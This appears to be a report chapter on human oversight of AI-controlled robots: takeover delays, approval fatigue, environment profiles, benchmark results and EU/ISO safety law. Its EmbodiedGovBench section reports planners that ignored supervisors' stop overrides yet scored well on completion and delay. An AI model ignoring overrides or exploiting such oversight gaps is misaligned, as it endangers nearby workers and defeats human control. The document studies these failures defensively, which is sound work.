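The burden on the supervisor is $C(I + L)$, where $C$ is the number of interventions, $I$ is the average number of actions the person takes in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in the same steps. In a simulated test, SafeDAgger, an older method, triggered 4 interventions per run, with about 5 actions in each. ThriftyDAgger triggered 1.35, with about 16 actions in each. If switching took no time, the burdens would be almost equal, at 19.5 steps for SafeDAgger and 21.3 for ThriftyDAgger. If each switch took 10 steps, the burdens would be 59.5 and 34.8. A few long interventions are therefore much easier than many short ones for a supervisor who has other work to do.

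### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots fitting rings over cylinders. Between the robots' requests for help, the participants played a card-matching game that stood in for other work. With HG-DAgger, they instead watched all three robots continuously and decided for themselves when to step in. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that a person would act differently from the robot, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for returning control to the robot.

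| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Rings fitted | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (constant watching) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People got more done when the robots asked for help at the right moments than when people watched everything themselves. The number of requests doesn't explain the whole difference, because robots using LazyDAgger asked only slightly more often than those using ThriftyDAgger but fitted barely half as many rings. The timing and length of the interventions seem to matter as well.

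The study is small, and its participants were 18 to 37 years old. They were told to drop the game as soon as a robot needed them, and a simulated robot could wait without risk to anyone. The results are good evidence about productivity but provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a person in danger.

### Intervention rate

Intervention rate is the share of a robot's working time in which a person is intervening or the robot has stopped to request help. For $N$ runs of $T$ steps, Kim, Park and colleagues define it as

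$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[m_{i,t}=1]$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if there is an intervention at step $t$ of run $i$. Companies like to report a low rate as a sign of autonomy, but a robot that never asks has a rate of zero however often it fails. Results from Hoque and colleagues' ring-fitting test, with one person helping one robot, show the problem:

| System | Interventions per run | Share of steps under human control | Runs completed |
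|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty check | 0.33 | 2% | 12 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.73 | 12% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.15 | 14% | 20 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 20% | 17 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1.35 | 20% | 20 of 20 |

(The shares are calculated from average action counts in successful runs, so they leave out the failures.)

The system with the lowest intervention rate failed in 8 of 20 runs. ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger had the same rate, but ThriftyDAgger finished every run and interrupted the person a third as often. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of interventions, the time they took and the success rate, all from the same runs.

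A high success rate doesn't show that a robot was safe. Kim, Park and colleagues note that a robot can use too much force or narrowly miss someone and still complete its task, and that a robot that stops early and leaves everything recoverable has failed at the task, but safely.

### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the bench robot has wedged a part in a fixture and calls an operator in another building. The takeover begins with an alert, which should identify the robot and show what it is holding and whether anyone is near it. The operator has to stop other work, look at the video and figure out what happened. In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2025), Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues argue that robots must clearly show their internal state and what they are about to do. During a takeover, that includes forces the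 camera can't show, such as how hard the arm is pressing on the fixture.

The operator then chooses how much control to take. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) compares several kinds of help, including choosing between options, controlling part of the motion and steering the whole robot, and selects the one that removes the most uncertainty for the effort it requires. A small input is sometimes enough. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies* describes two commands on which a robot model always picked up the wrong object. When a person steered it towards the right one, it succeeded every time. The person's input made up less than a quarter of the motion, and the robot handled the grasp itself.

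In blended control, software mixes the person's command with the robot's:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{person}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

When $\alpha$ = 1, the person has full control. Blending can make fine work easier, but it can also weaken an urgent correction. If the robot's own command is to move towards someone at 0.3 metres per second, the operator commands 0.2 metres per second away from them, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the arm still moves towards the person at 0.05 metres per second. A command to back away or stop should therefore take full effect immediately. Systems that decide who leads according to how reliable each side's input seems should also never be able to override a person who is trying to stop the robot.

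Returning control to the robot needs as much care as taking it. ThriftyDAgger switches back automatically once its conditions are met. This is convenient in a simulator, but when a robot works near people, it might start to move on its own while the operator still believes they are in control. It is safer for the operator to release control explicitly, and for the robot then to discard its old planned movements and check the scene again, as it would after a stop.

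### A delay budget for a remote operator

The time from the robot's need for help to its first corrected movement is the sum of several delays. The values below are assumptions for a fairly simple problem:

| Step | Operator watching this robot | Operator doing other work |
|---|---|---|
| Robot detects the problem | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Alert and video reach the operator | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Operator turns to the robot | 0.5 s | 5.0 s |
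| Operator understands the situation | 2.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Operator chooses and enters a command | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot checks the command and starts | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 4.3 s | 15.8 s |

Measurements from automated driving suggest that these human delays are realistic. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, and more slowly if they had been using a handheld device. Many of those studies involved urgent situations. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers had no time pressure, and some took control in about 2 seconds while others needed more than 25. All of these drivers were already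 sitting at the wheel of the one vehicle they had to control, whereas a remote operator starts with less information.

At 0.25 metres per second, the robot would travel about 1.1 metres in 4.3 seconds and 4 metres in 15.8 seconds. A person could walk 7 metres in the shorter time and 25 metres in the longer. A remote operator therefore cannot replace a protective stop. A faster network would hardly help, because the connection accounts for only 0.4 seconds of either time.

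The connection matters more once the operator is steering. If 0.4 seconds pass between a movement and the operator's correction, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 10 centimetres before it responds. To keep that distance to 2 centimetres, the arm must move no faster than 0.05 metres per second.

While the robot waits for the operator, it should be in the exit state planned for that part of the task, with its protective stop still active. Someone at the bench may come over to see what is wrong, so a light or display should show that the robot is waiting for a remote operator and might move again. If nobody answers within a set time, the robot should call someone on site and either stay where it is or move to a resting position approved in advance.

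### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can keep working. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to get it working again. While one robot works alone, the person can help others, so

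$$\text{Fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

A robot that works for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help has a fan-out of 11. This is an upper limit, reached only if requests never overlap, the person switches between robots instantly, no task needs more help than usual, and the person has nothing else to do.

If requests come at random times, robots have to queue. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the working time and the length of each intervention vary randomly around those averages.

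| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 12 s |
| 5 | 44% | 28 s |
| 8 | 66% | 65 s |
| 11 | 84% | 129 s |

At the theoretical limit of 11 robots, the average wait is more than two minutes, in addition to the delays in the takeover budget. A site that wants help to begin within half a minute on average could assign this person five robots. If some requests need help sooner, even five may be too many.

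Hoque and colleagues' study shows the same effect. Robots using ThriftyDAgger took 793 actions on their own for every 179 the person took, a fan-out of 5.4. With only three robots, the person was controlling them about half the time, yet each robot still spent 7 percent of the run waiting.

The fan-out formula also assumes that a robot can detect when it needs help. If robots sometimes fail without asking for help, the person has to watch them even between requests and loses the spare time that the formula includes.

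### What happens to people who supervise automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a basic difficulty: designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave people to watch for the rest. Research on vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The operator also loses practice while the machine does the routine work, but has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill. ThriftyDAgger is designed to give people such cases, since it selects the strangest and riskiest 1 percent of situations for them to handle.

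Endsley and Kiris (1995) measured part of this effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They still took in the information in front of them but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller when the system gave advice and the person made the decision. This is a reason to let the bench robot's supervisor sometimes choose between grasps, although it would add to the number of requests.

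*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews later experiments. Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. Both beginners and experts become complacent, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as when someone assembles a product beside a robot or supervises several robots at once. People also follow wrong advice from automated aids and overlook problems that the aids fail to report.

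The robot studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine when robots should ask for help and how much work that help takes. REALM reduces the effort of helping a robot, Yuan and colleagues report fewer interventions by users, and INSIGHT tests whether the robot asks at the right time. These results are useful, but they don't measure how often a supervisor approves a dangerous action.

### Approval fatigue in software

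The best field data on approvals comes from software agents. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. To measure how well people review requests, a company would need to know what share of the harmful requests they refused.

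Still, a habit of accepting requests without reading them could easily form. Suppose a worker gets 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. Someone who accepts everything unread will be right 99.95 percent of the time and will typically go about a month before accepting a dangerous one. Reading each request for 10 seconds would take about 17 minutes a day, with no visible benefit on almost all days.

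People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

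That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, since a programmer can often undo a bad edit. It would be much riskier with a robot that moves beside people, because the supervisor may interrupt only after the robot has made contact with someone. A factory therefore can't use these numbers to predict its own acceptance rate, but they are a good reason not to rely on a worker who sees the same harmless request all day.

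### Which remedies have support

Asking people less often has the best support in the robot studies. KnowNo asked at 58 percent of steps in the sorting task, while a simpler rule with the same share of correct plans asked at 72 percent. ThriftyDAgger's participants dealt with about a third as many interventions as SafeDAgger's and got more done on both jobs. However, these studies measured efficiency. If software removes the routine requests, people may not give the remaining ones the extra attention they deserve. It also becomes more important that the software never removes a dangerous request.

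Showing people the consequences of an action may improve their decisions. A request could draw the arm's planned path over a live image of the bench and mark where the part would fall if the grip failed. Endsley and Kiris's results support this indirectly, because people lost understanding even though they still had access to the information. KnowNo shows people the remaining options in words, but its experiments assumed correct answers, so they can't show whether this helped. A builder could test whether the picture helps by giving people a mix of safe and unsafe requests, with and without it, and counting the unsafe ones they accept.

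The evidence on drills is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. But *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. People in the driving studies also responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover. Drills should therefore include failures as well as the normal procedure, for example by having the robot propose a grasp when a person's hand is in the way.

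A site can also measure how well someone reviews by sending them staged requests, as long as accepting one can never move a real robot. If the person refuses all 59 unsafe requests in a test, the site can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent of similar unsafe requests. Their miss rate in daily work could be higher if they recognise the tests or try harder during them.

Two people who approve the same request are unlikely to make independent errors, because they usually see the same image and the same reassuring description, and each may assume that the other has checked. If each missed 20 percent of dangerous requests independently, both would miss only 4 percent, but the real figure is probably higher. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second approval also adds delay, during which the scene can change. It makes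 most sense for slow decisions, such as raising a speed limit, and the second person should inspect the workspace directly instead of looking at the first person's screen.

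## How the rules change from simulation to laboratory to shared workspace

Approvals, low speeds and constant supervision are justified when a robot works beside people, but they would only slow down a team still testing in simulation. An environment profile is the set of limits and approval rules for one setting. The robot's software can load a stricter or looser profile without any change to the planner.

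Qin and colleagues make the active rules $\Pi$ depend on three inputs:

$$\Pi = \Pi(\mathcal{E},\ \mathcal{O},\ \mathcal{H})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment profile, $\mathcal{O}$ is the organisation's own policy and $\mathcal{H}$ describes who may approve or intervene. The paper outlines four environment profiles: simulation, a real robot, a space shared with people, and testing. The testing profile mainly adds logging and rollback trials. The paper gives no speeds or forces for any profile, so each site has to choose its own.

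### Rules in laboratories and at pilot sites

A bad command wastes computing time in simulation, but in a laboratory it can move a real robot arm towards the person who wrote it. Universities manage this risk mostly through rules for how people behave.

The University of Illinois' *Robot Manipulator Safety Rules* tell anyone running new code to watch the robot with a hand on the emergency stop. The University of Maryland says the button should be within easy reach and strongly recommends having a second person in the room. The University of Rochester's *Robot Lab Rules* forbid working in the lab alone. A second person matters because someone pinned by a robot arm may not be able to reach the button.

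Keeping a hand on the stop button works best with a low speed limit, because the arm keeps moving until the person reacts. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* requires such a limit while someone is teaching a robot its movements. Labs should also treat new model weights or a changed prompt as new code, because either can change how a robot moves even when the program stays the same.

Microsoft tells people to stay outside the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power. That rule suits most work, but researchers studying handovers between robots and people can't follow it. They need a separate procedure for the time a person spends within the robot's reach. The University of Texas at Austin's *Robotic Safety* asks whoever writes a procedure to decide which steps need sign-off, by whom and when. Such a sign-off resembles an approval gate, except that the robot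 can still move if nobody signs.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) reports that driverless shuttles in public trials in Singapore's Punggol district keep a safety operator on board until they comply with TR 68, the country's technical reference for autonomous vehicles. A few weeks without incident are therefore not enough to remove the operator.

The white paper also reports advice from Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council that any team member should be able to stop an unsafe operation without fear of reprisal. The council also recommends a sign at each emergency stop showing whether it halts one zone, one subsystem or everything. Without the sign, someone who presses the nearest button might stop the conveyor but leave the robot running.

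The table combines these practices with the profiles. A "proposal" comes from a research paper or white paper and is not binding. A "laboratory rule" applies to the users of the lab that published it.

| | Simulation | Laboratory | Shared workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be hurt | Nobody | Researchers, students and visitors | Workers and passers-by |
| Speed and force | Relaxed force limits (proposal) | Stricter motion limits (proposal); low speed during teaching (laboratory rule) | Restricted zones and gentler grasps (proposal); separation or contact limits (safety standard) |
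| Approvals | None (proposal) | Sign-off on chosen steps (laboratory rule) | Required for listed actions (proposal) |
| Who holds the stop button | Nobody | Whoever runs new code (laboratory rule) | Any worker may stop the robot (official advice); safety operator on board (condition of the shuttle trials) |
| Automatic retries | Allowed (proposal) | Pause and ask a person if the robot is holding something fragile (proposal) | Pause when someone comes close and resume after clearance (proposal) |
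| Logging | Requests, decisions and interventions, with extra detail in tests (proposal) | The same (proposal) | The same (proposal), plus a review of near misses (official advice) |
| Software updates | No special rule | First run with a hand on the stop (laboratory rule) | New validation after each update (proposal) |

The rules in force mostly concern people and buttons. The entries about what an AI planner may do are nearly all proposals.

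### The laboratory exemption in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from January 2027. Article 2(2)(m) excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories".

A one-off humanoid that a university builds for an experiment probably qualifies, but a commercial arm probably doesn't, even if it is only ever used in a lab, because its manufacturer built it for general sale. The regulation's definitions don't include "temporary" or "laboratory", so a research robot that has been in the same lab for five years is a borderline case.

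The exclusion also stops applying when the robot leaves the lab. If the university moves its humanoid to a hospital corridor for regular deliveries, the robot is no longer in temporary laboratory use. The university may then count as the manufacturer, because Article 3(18)(b) includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use.

Article 4(2) has a separate rule for trade fairs, exhibitions and demonstrations. EU countries may not prevent the display of a machine that fails to comply, as long as a visible sign states that it doesn't comply and won't go on the market until it does. During demonstrations, there must also be "adequate measures" to protect people, which the article doesn't specify. Because a sign can't protect people from a falling humanoid, an exhibitor would still need a barrier or enough empty floor around the robot.

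A laboratory whose robot is exempt from product law still has duties as an employer. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks and train their staff, and a 2009 directive sets minimum requirements for work equipment. Researchers employed by a university are workers under these directives, but students without an employment contract may depend more on national law and the university's own rules.

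Studies with members of the public usually need an ethics review as well. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) advises researchers to complete this review, visit the deployment site, and test as much as possible in the lab before starting pilot tests on site.

### How the wrong profile removes protection

In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the software detected 24.2 percent of cases in which a person came too close, compared with about two thirds of force and speed violations. It used the proximity signal only if the profile's sensitivity setting was above 0.7, and only the profile for shared workspaces met that condition.

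They estimate that this profile was active in about a third of trials, but their set-up chose among the four profiles with equal probability, which would make it a quarter. In that case, even perfect detection under the shared profile would have produced an overall rate of only about 25 percent, so the 24.2 percent mostly reflects how often the software had the right profile loaded. The figure is also rough, because only about 83 of the 1,000 trials would have included a proximity event.

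Qin and colleagues call this a calibration problem and point out that the other profiles ignore the signal by design. Ignoring it is reasonable in simulation, where nobody can get hurt, but much harder to justify for the real-robot profile, because laboratories have people in them. This software would not respond to a student who walked up to a robot running under that profile.

The testing profile could be just as misleading. Its sensitivity is 0.5, so in this simulation the software misses about half of the violations it looks for, and it ignores proximity. An engineer might load this profile for the first trial with a person because "testing" sounds cautious. If an accident then happened, the software would log it in detail but would not try to prevent it.

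Running a robot under the wrong profile can cause more missed detections than a weak detector. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of approaching people, but the robot runs under the wrong profile 1 percent of the time and misses everyone during that time. The overall miss rate is about 1.1 percent, or 11 times the detector's own rate.

A robot can end up running the wrong profile in several ways. Someone may copy a configuration file from the simulator and forget to change one line. A mobile robot may start in a locked storeroom under the correct profile and then drive into an aisle where people walk. Or a visitor may open the storeroom door while the robot is still inside.

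Qin and colleagues suggest raising the sensitivity when the system expects people to be nearby. This would reduce false alarms elsewhere, but it would not protect people whose presence was unexpected. A physical robot is safer if it starts under the shared-workspace profile and relaxes it only while something, such as a locked and interlocked door, confirms that the space is empty. The robot should also reject the simulation profile whenever real motors are connected, and a change of profile should cancel any approval a person gave under the old one.

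These precautions can still fail, so the certified protective stop should work the same way under every profile. In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, the checks made before movement missed 19 of 499 unauthorised actions. The researchers attribute these misses to violations that depend on context, such as using a registered skill outside its permitted profile.

### EmbodiedGovBench

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a test of whether a robot stays under control when its rules, software or surroundings change. It has seven dimensions:

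| Dimension | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Does the robot use only the skills it is permitted to use? |
| Drift | Does it still follow its rules when sensors or connections get worse? |
| Recovery | Does it handle failures safely, and involve a person when needed? |
| Policy portability | Do its rules remain valid in a new setting? |
| Upgrades | Does it check its plan again after a software change? |
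| Human override | How quickly does it respond to a person's intervention? |
| Audit | Does it record what happened and who authorised it? |

Of the benchmark's dimensions, policy portability matters most when a robot changes settings. The benchmark gives the example of a rule that is valid in simulation but fails in a public area. It also includes a measure of silent failures, in which a rule stops being valid and the system doesn't notice. But the researchers have not tested portability, which would require at least two different environments. The published scores for software changes match an average of the four upgrade measures alone, so a high total score is no evidence that a robot's rules will remain valid in a new setting.

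In 25 simulated household scenarios, a simulated supervisor overrode the robot partway through a task, telling it to stop, change its limits or end a series of actions. The tests compared four planners, two of them simplified imitations of published designs. One planner chooses actions that seem feasible, and another writes program code to combine the robot's skills. A third pursues only the task, and the fourth is the third with a filter added that checks permissions and software versions, among other things.

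| Planner | Overrides detected | Overrides obeyed | Delay score (lower is better) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility-based | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Task only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Code-writing | 56% | 40% | 0.84 | 92% |
| With the added filter | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 52% |

The delay and task-completion scores both favour planners that miss overrides. Planners that never detected an override have the best delay score because they had no response to time. They also completed every task, including any that the supervisor had told them to stop. A useful test would count an ignored override as an infinite delay and give no credit for a task completed after an order to stop it. The code-writing planner's median delay would then be infinite, since it obeyed fewer than half of the overrides. The results also give no unit for the delay score, so readers cannot convert it into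 a stopping distance.

The filtered planner succeeded in all 25 attempts. This is encouraging, but with so few attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result is also not very surprising, because the filter's main parts match what the benchmark measures.

Across all 125 scenarios, the filtered planner scored 0.94 out of 1 for staying under control, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the others. It completed 69.6 percent of tasks, while the others completed 88 to 90 percent. That shortfall includes tasks the planner correctly abandoned. Software updates remained difficult even for this planner, which noticed every one but scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan afterwards. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use.

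### What to show before the next setting

Software companies often block a release automatically if it fails a fixed set of tests. According to *ROBOGATE* (2026), a paper on finding failures in robot policies, robotics has no established equivalent. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also find no globally recognised test of whether behaviour trained in simulation will transfer safely to the real world. They write that accuracy often falls from 95 percent in the lab to 60 percent in the field, but cite no study for these numbers.

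*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes testing robots in stages. The team first tests the robot's policies on recorded or simulated data, including unusual and hostile inputs. It then runs the hardware with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, it supervises trials of specific procedures, with stop conditions written down in advance. After that, it introduces faults, such as conflicting sensor readings. The robot should work unattended for longer or with more freedom only after these tests.

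This order suits an automated laboratory where people can stand back. For a robot at a shared bench, it makes more sense to introduce the faults before anyone stands within reach. An engineer might set these conditions for the robot that fetches parts:

| Next setting | What the team should show first |
|---|---|
| A real arm in an empty cell | In simulation, the robot stays within its limits despite wrong instructions, frozen images and misplaced parts |
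| The same cell with a trained person inside | The arm stops within the planned distance at full load, including when the team disconnects a sensor or moves a camera |
| A supervised pilot at the real bench | The trained person can stop the robot and free a trapped dummy hand, and the protective stop covers every approach to the bench |
| Normal work at that bench | The pilot ran for its planned length without meeting a stop condition, and the team has explained every near miss |

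The team should write down the conditions for stopping the pilot before it begins, because people may be tempted to explain away a bad result after months of work. Reasonable conditions include any unplanned contact with a person, any failed protective stop and any robot movement after approval is withdrawn. A short pilot can reveal faults that would rule out going further, but even one without an accident can't establish that the accident rate is low.

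Teams should take the same measurements in each setting. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends a small set of core measures for simulation, lab checks, very small pilots and field studies. A team that measured only completed tasks would miss a change in stopping time, for example. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second stops in 0.3 seconds in simulation but needs 0.5 seconds with a real part in its gripper, the protective separation distance grows by 0.42 metres. Of that, 0.32 metres is the distance a person walks in the extra time.

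*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that when a real robot fails, the team should include the failure in its simulations and run them again. A software update should also send the robot back to an earlier stage, because the existing evidence applies to the version that the team tested.

A team also needs to know which conditions it has tested only in simulation. *RoboFACTS* (2026) describes a tool that runs the same planned trial in simulation and then on hardware, and reports which conditions still lack hardware evidence. The tool also checks that each trial happened as intended, since a program can exit normally even if the robot did nothing. In one case it detected that a drone motor had not started. In another study, counting unusable trials would have raised the error for one condition by 7 percent. The studies were small and came from one laboratory.

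Gao and colleagues recommend recording the hardware and software versions, the operating limits, the remaining risks and what nobody has tested. They also want acceptance tests to check that monitors, limits, fallback controllers and brakes work together during a fault. Parts that pass separate tests might still fail together, for instance if the brakes engage before the fallback controller has moved the arm off someone's hand.

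Checklists can show how much of this evidence is missing. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. The best, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12 percent of them. Only 3.4 percent of the models met even one criterion for safety and compliance, compared with 22 percent of the 50 highest-scoring models.

These figures don't mean that the other models are unsafe. A language model scored each one from its published paper and marked a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it. When checked against an expert's scores for three papers, it missed 22.6 percent of the criteria that the expert considered met. Some criteria also concern the surrounding system, which a paper about a model may not need to describe. Still, a buyer can't rely on a model's paper for safety evidence.

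A total score is also a poor basis for letting a robot near people, because a robot could meet 148 of 149 criteria and still lack a working stop. Certain criteria should be compulsory, so that a robot that fails any of them stays in its current setting whatever its total score.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026) proposes using how often people intervene and how long recovery takes as signs of readiness. These measures are useful in a pilot if the team also counts the times someone should have intervened but didn't. Otherwise, a robot might look ready because its supervisor has stopped paying attention and so intervenes less.

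Passing in one place is also weak evidence that a robot will pass in another. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore recommend limiting each certification to a specific use, such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that tests of service robots in three real uses produced no directly comparable numbers, although the evaluators learned a lot from seeing the robots on site. A company that moves its bench robot to a loading dock should therefore repeat the pilot there.

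### What simulation cannot show about people

Simulation is useful for rare combinations of events, such as a camera failure during a handover, because a team can repeat them thousands of times without risk. But a simulated person does only what a programmer or a model makes them do, so looking realistic doesn't mean they behave as a real person would. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a simulator's model of human behaviour needs checking against physical outcomes, as its friction and sensor models do.

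People also adapt their behaviour to the robot. If the bench robot always slows down in time, workers may start reaching past it to save a few seconds. A simulation based on how they moved in the first week would underestimate how often they come close to it. If the robot stops too often, someone may cover a sensor or prop open a gate. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that workers who lose confidence in a system may override it in ways that create new risks.

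The tests of human authority have the same gap. Qin and colleagues used random approvals, and EmbodiedGovBench used automatic overrides. In both, the software received a clear signal at a set moment, whereas a real supervisor first has to notice the problem.

Laboratory studies with volunteers can measure things such as how quickly people find the stop button or whether they understand a warning light. But volunteers know they are in a study and usually leave after about an hour, so habits that take weeks to form will appear only in a pilot with the people who normally work in the space. The pilot should last long enough for the robot's novelty to wear off, and the team should compare how close people stand to the robot and how often they intervene in the first and last weeks.

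## What standards and law require where people work

Whoever sells or installs a robot must comply with the law, even after a successful pilot. In the European Union, the main product law for robots at work is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It sets general requirements, and engineers find most of the detail in voluntary standards such as ISO 10218. The United States relies more on the employer's duty to protect workers.

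### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, but it gives no stopping time or failure rate. A manufacturer can design its own solution and show that it meets the requirement, or follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Authorities can still order a company to withdraw a compliant machine that turns out to be dangerous.

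The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. An annex to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition of the standard for industrial robots, matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the old directive. It marks the directive's whole chapter on the risks of mobile machinery as "not covered". The maker of a wheeled robot with an arm therefore can't use this standard to show that the robot drives safely.

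The presumption can also end. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the Official Journal's list under the old directive on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals that list 135 days later, on 20 January 2027. The presumption will then depend on a new list under the Machinery Regulation. In April, the Commission was still checking existing standards for gaps before carrying them over, according to draft minutes (European Commission, 2026). Without a new listing, a robot built to ISO 10218 would be just as safe, but its maker would have to show separately how the robot meets each legal requirement.

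Even the September listing was in doubt for a time, which IBF Solutions attributes to an unresolved copyright issue after a European Court of Justice ruling. Standards bodies sell their texts, so a worker who wants to check the rules for a nearby robot may have to pay. ISO (2025) charges 227 Swiss francs for Part 2 of ISO 10218 alone.

Britain has a similar system of designated standards. Under a UK government notice (2026), a general standard, such as one on a single type of safeguard, gives a presumption of conformity only if a standard for the particular machine, or the manufacturer's own risk assessment, shows that the safeguard is adequate for that machine.

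### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the part and the surrounding equipment. The 2025 edition sets out safety functions in much more detail than the 2011 edition. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 labels each function as mandatory, conditional or optional. Emergency stops, protective stops and reduced speed are mandatory, while an enabling switch is conditional.

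Part 1 also has clauses on limiting a robot's stopping time and distance, and a mandatory annex on measuring them. Speed and separation monitoring depends on these measurements.

The new edition divides robots into two classes. Class I is for robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard, and Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. IBF Solutions reports that their safety functions usually need only performance level *b*, whereas most other robots must meet higher requirements. Level *b* allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures per hour as level *d*. This is reasonable for such weak robots, but the class describes the robot without its tool. If someone attaches a blade, the integrator must address the added hazard under Part 2.

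For the same reason, the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to BSI's edition, only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. An arm with force limits may be suitable for handing over a cardboard box but not a sheet of glass. A buyer who sees "collaborative" in a brochure should therefore ask which task, tool and workspace the seller has assessed. Part 2 also took over most of ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits described earlier.

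Cybersecurity is another addition, as far as it affects the robot's safety. Someone who can change a speed limit over the network can defeat a protective stop that depends on it, even if every safety component works. The Machinery Regulation separately requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks and machines to record changes to their software. Machines must also be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of their safety software for five years after each upload. Investigators could use this log to check whether someone had relaxed a robot's limits before an accident.

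### Who is responsible for what

For the robot that fetches parts from a workshop bench, the duties might be divided like this:

| Who | What they are responsible for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | The arm, its safety functions and its instructions (Part 1) | States how far the arm travels before stopping with a full load |
| Integrator | The complete application (Part 2) | Checks whether the gripper could trap a hand against this bench |
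| Employer | Safe use, under workplace law | Trains workers and keeps the sensors uncovered |

These duties can easily be missed when they are split between two companies. The manufacturer doesn't know where the bench will be, and the integrator may not know how the robot's planner generates movements. If the manufacturer updates the planner so that the arm can also reach over the bench, the integrator's check for trapped hands may no longer be valid.

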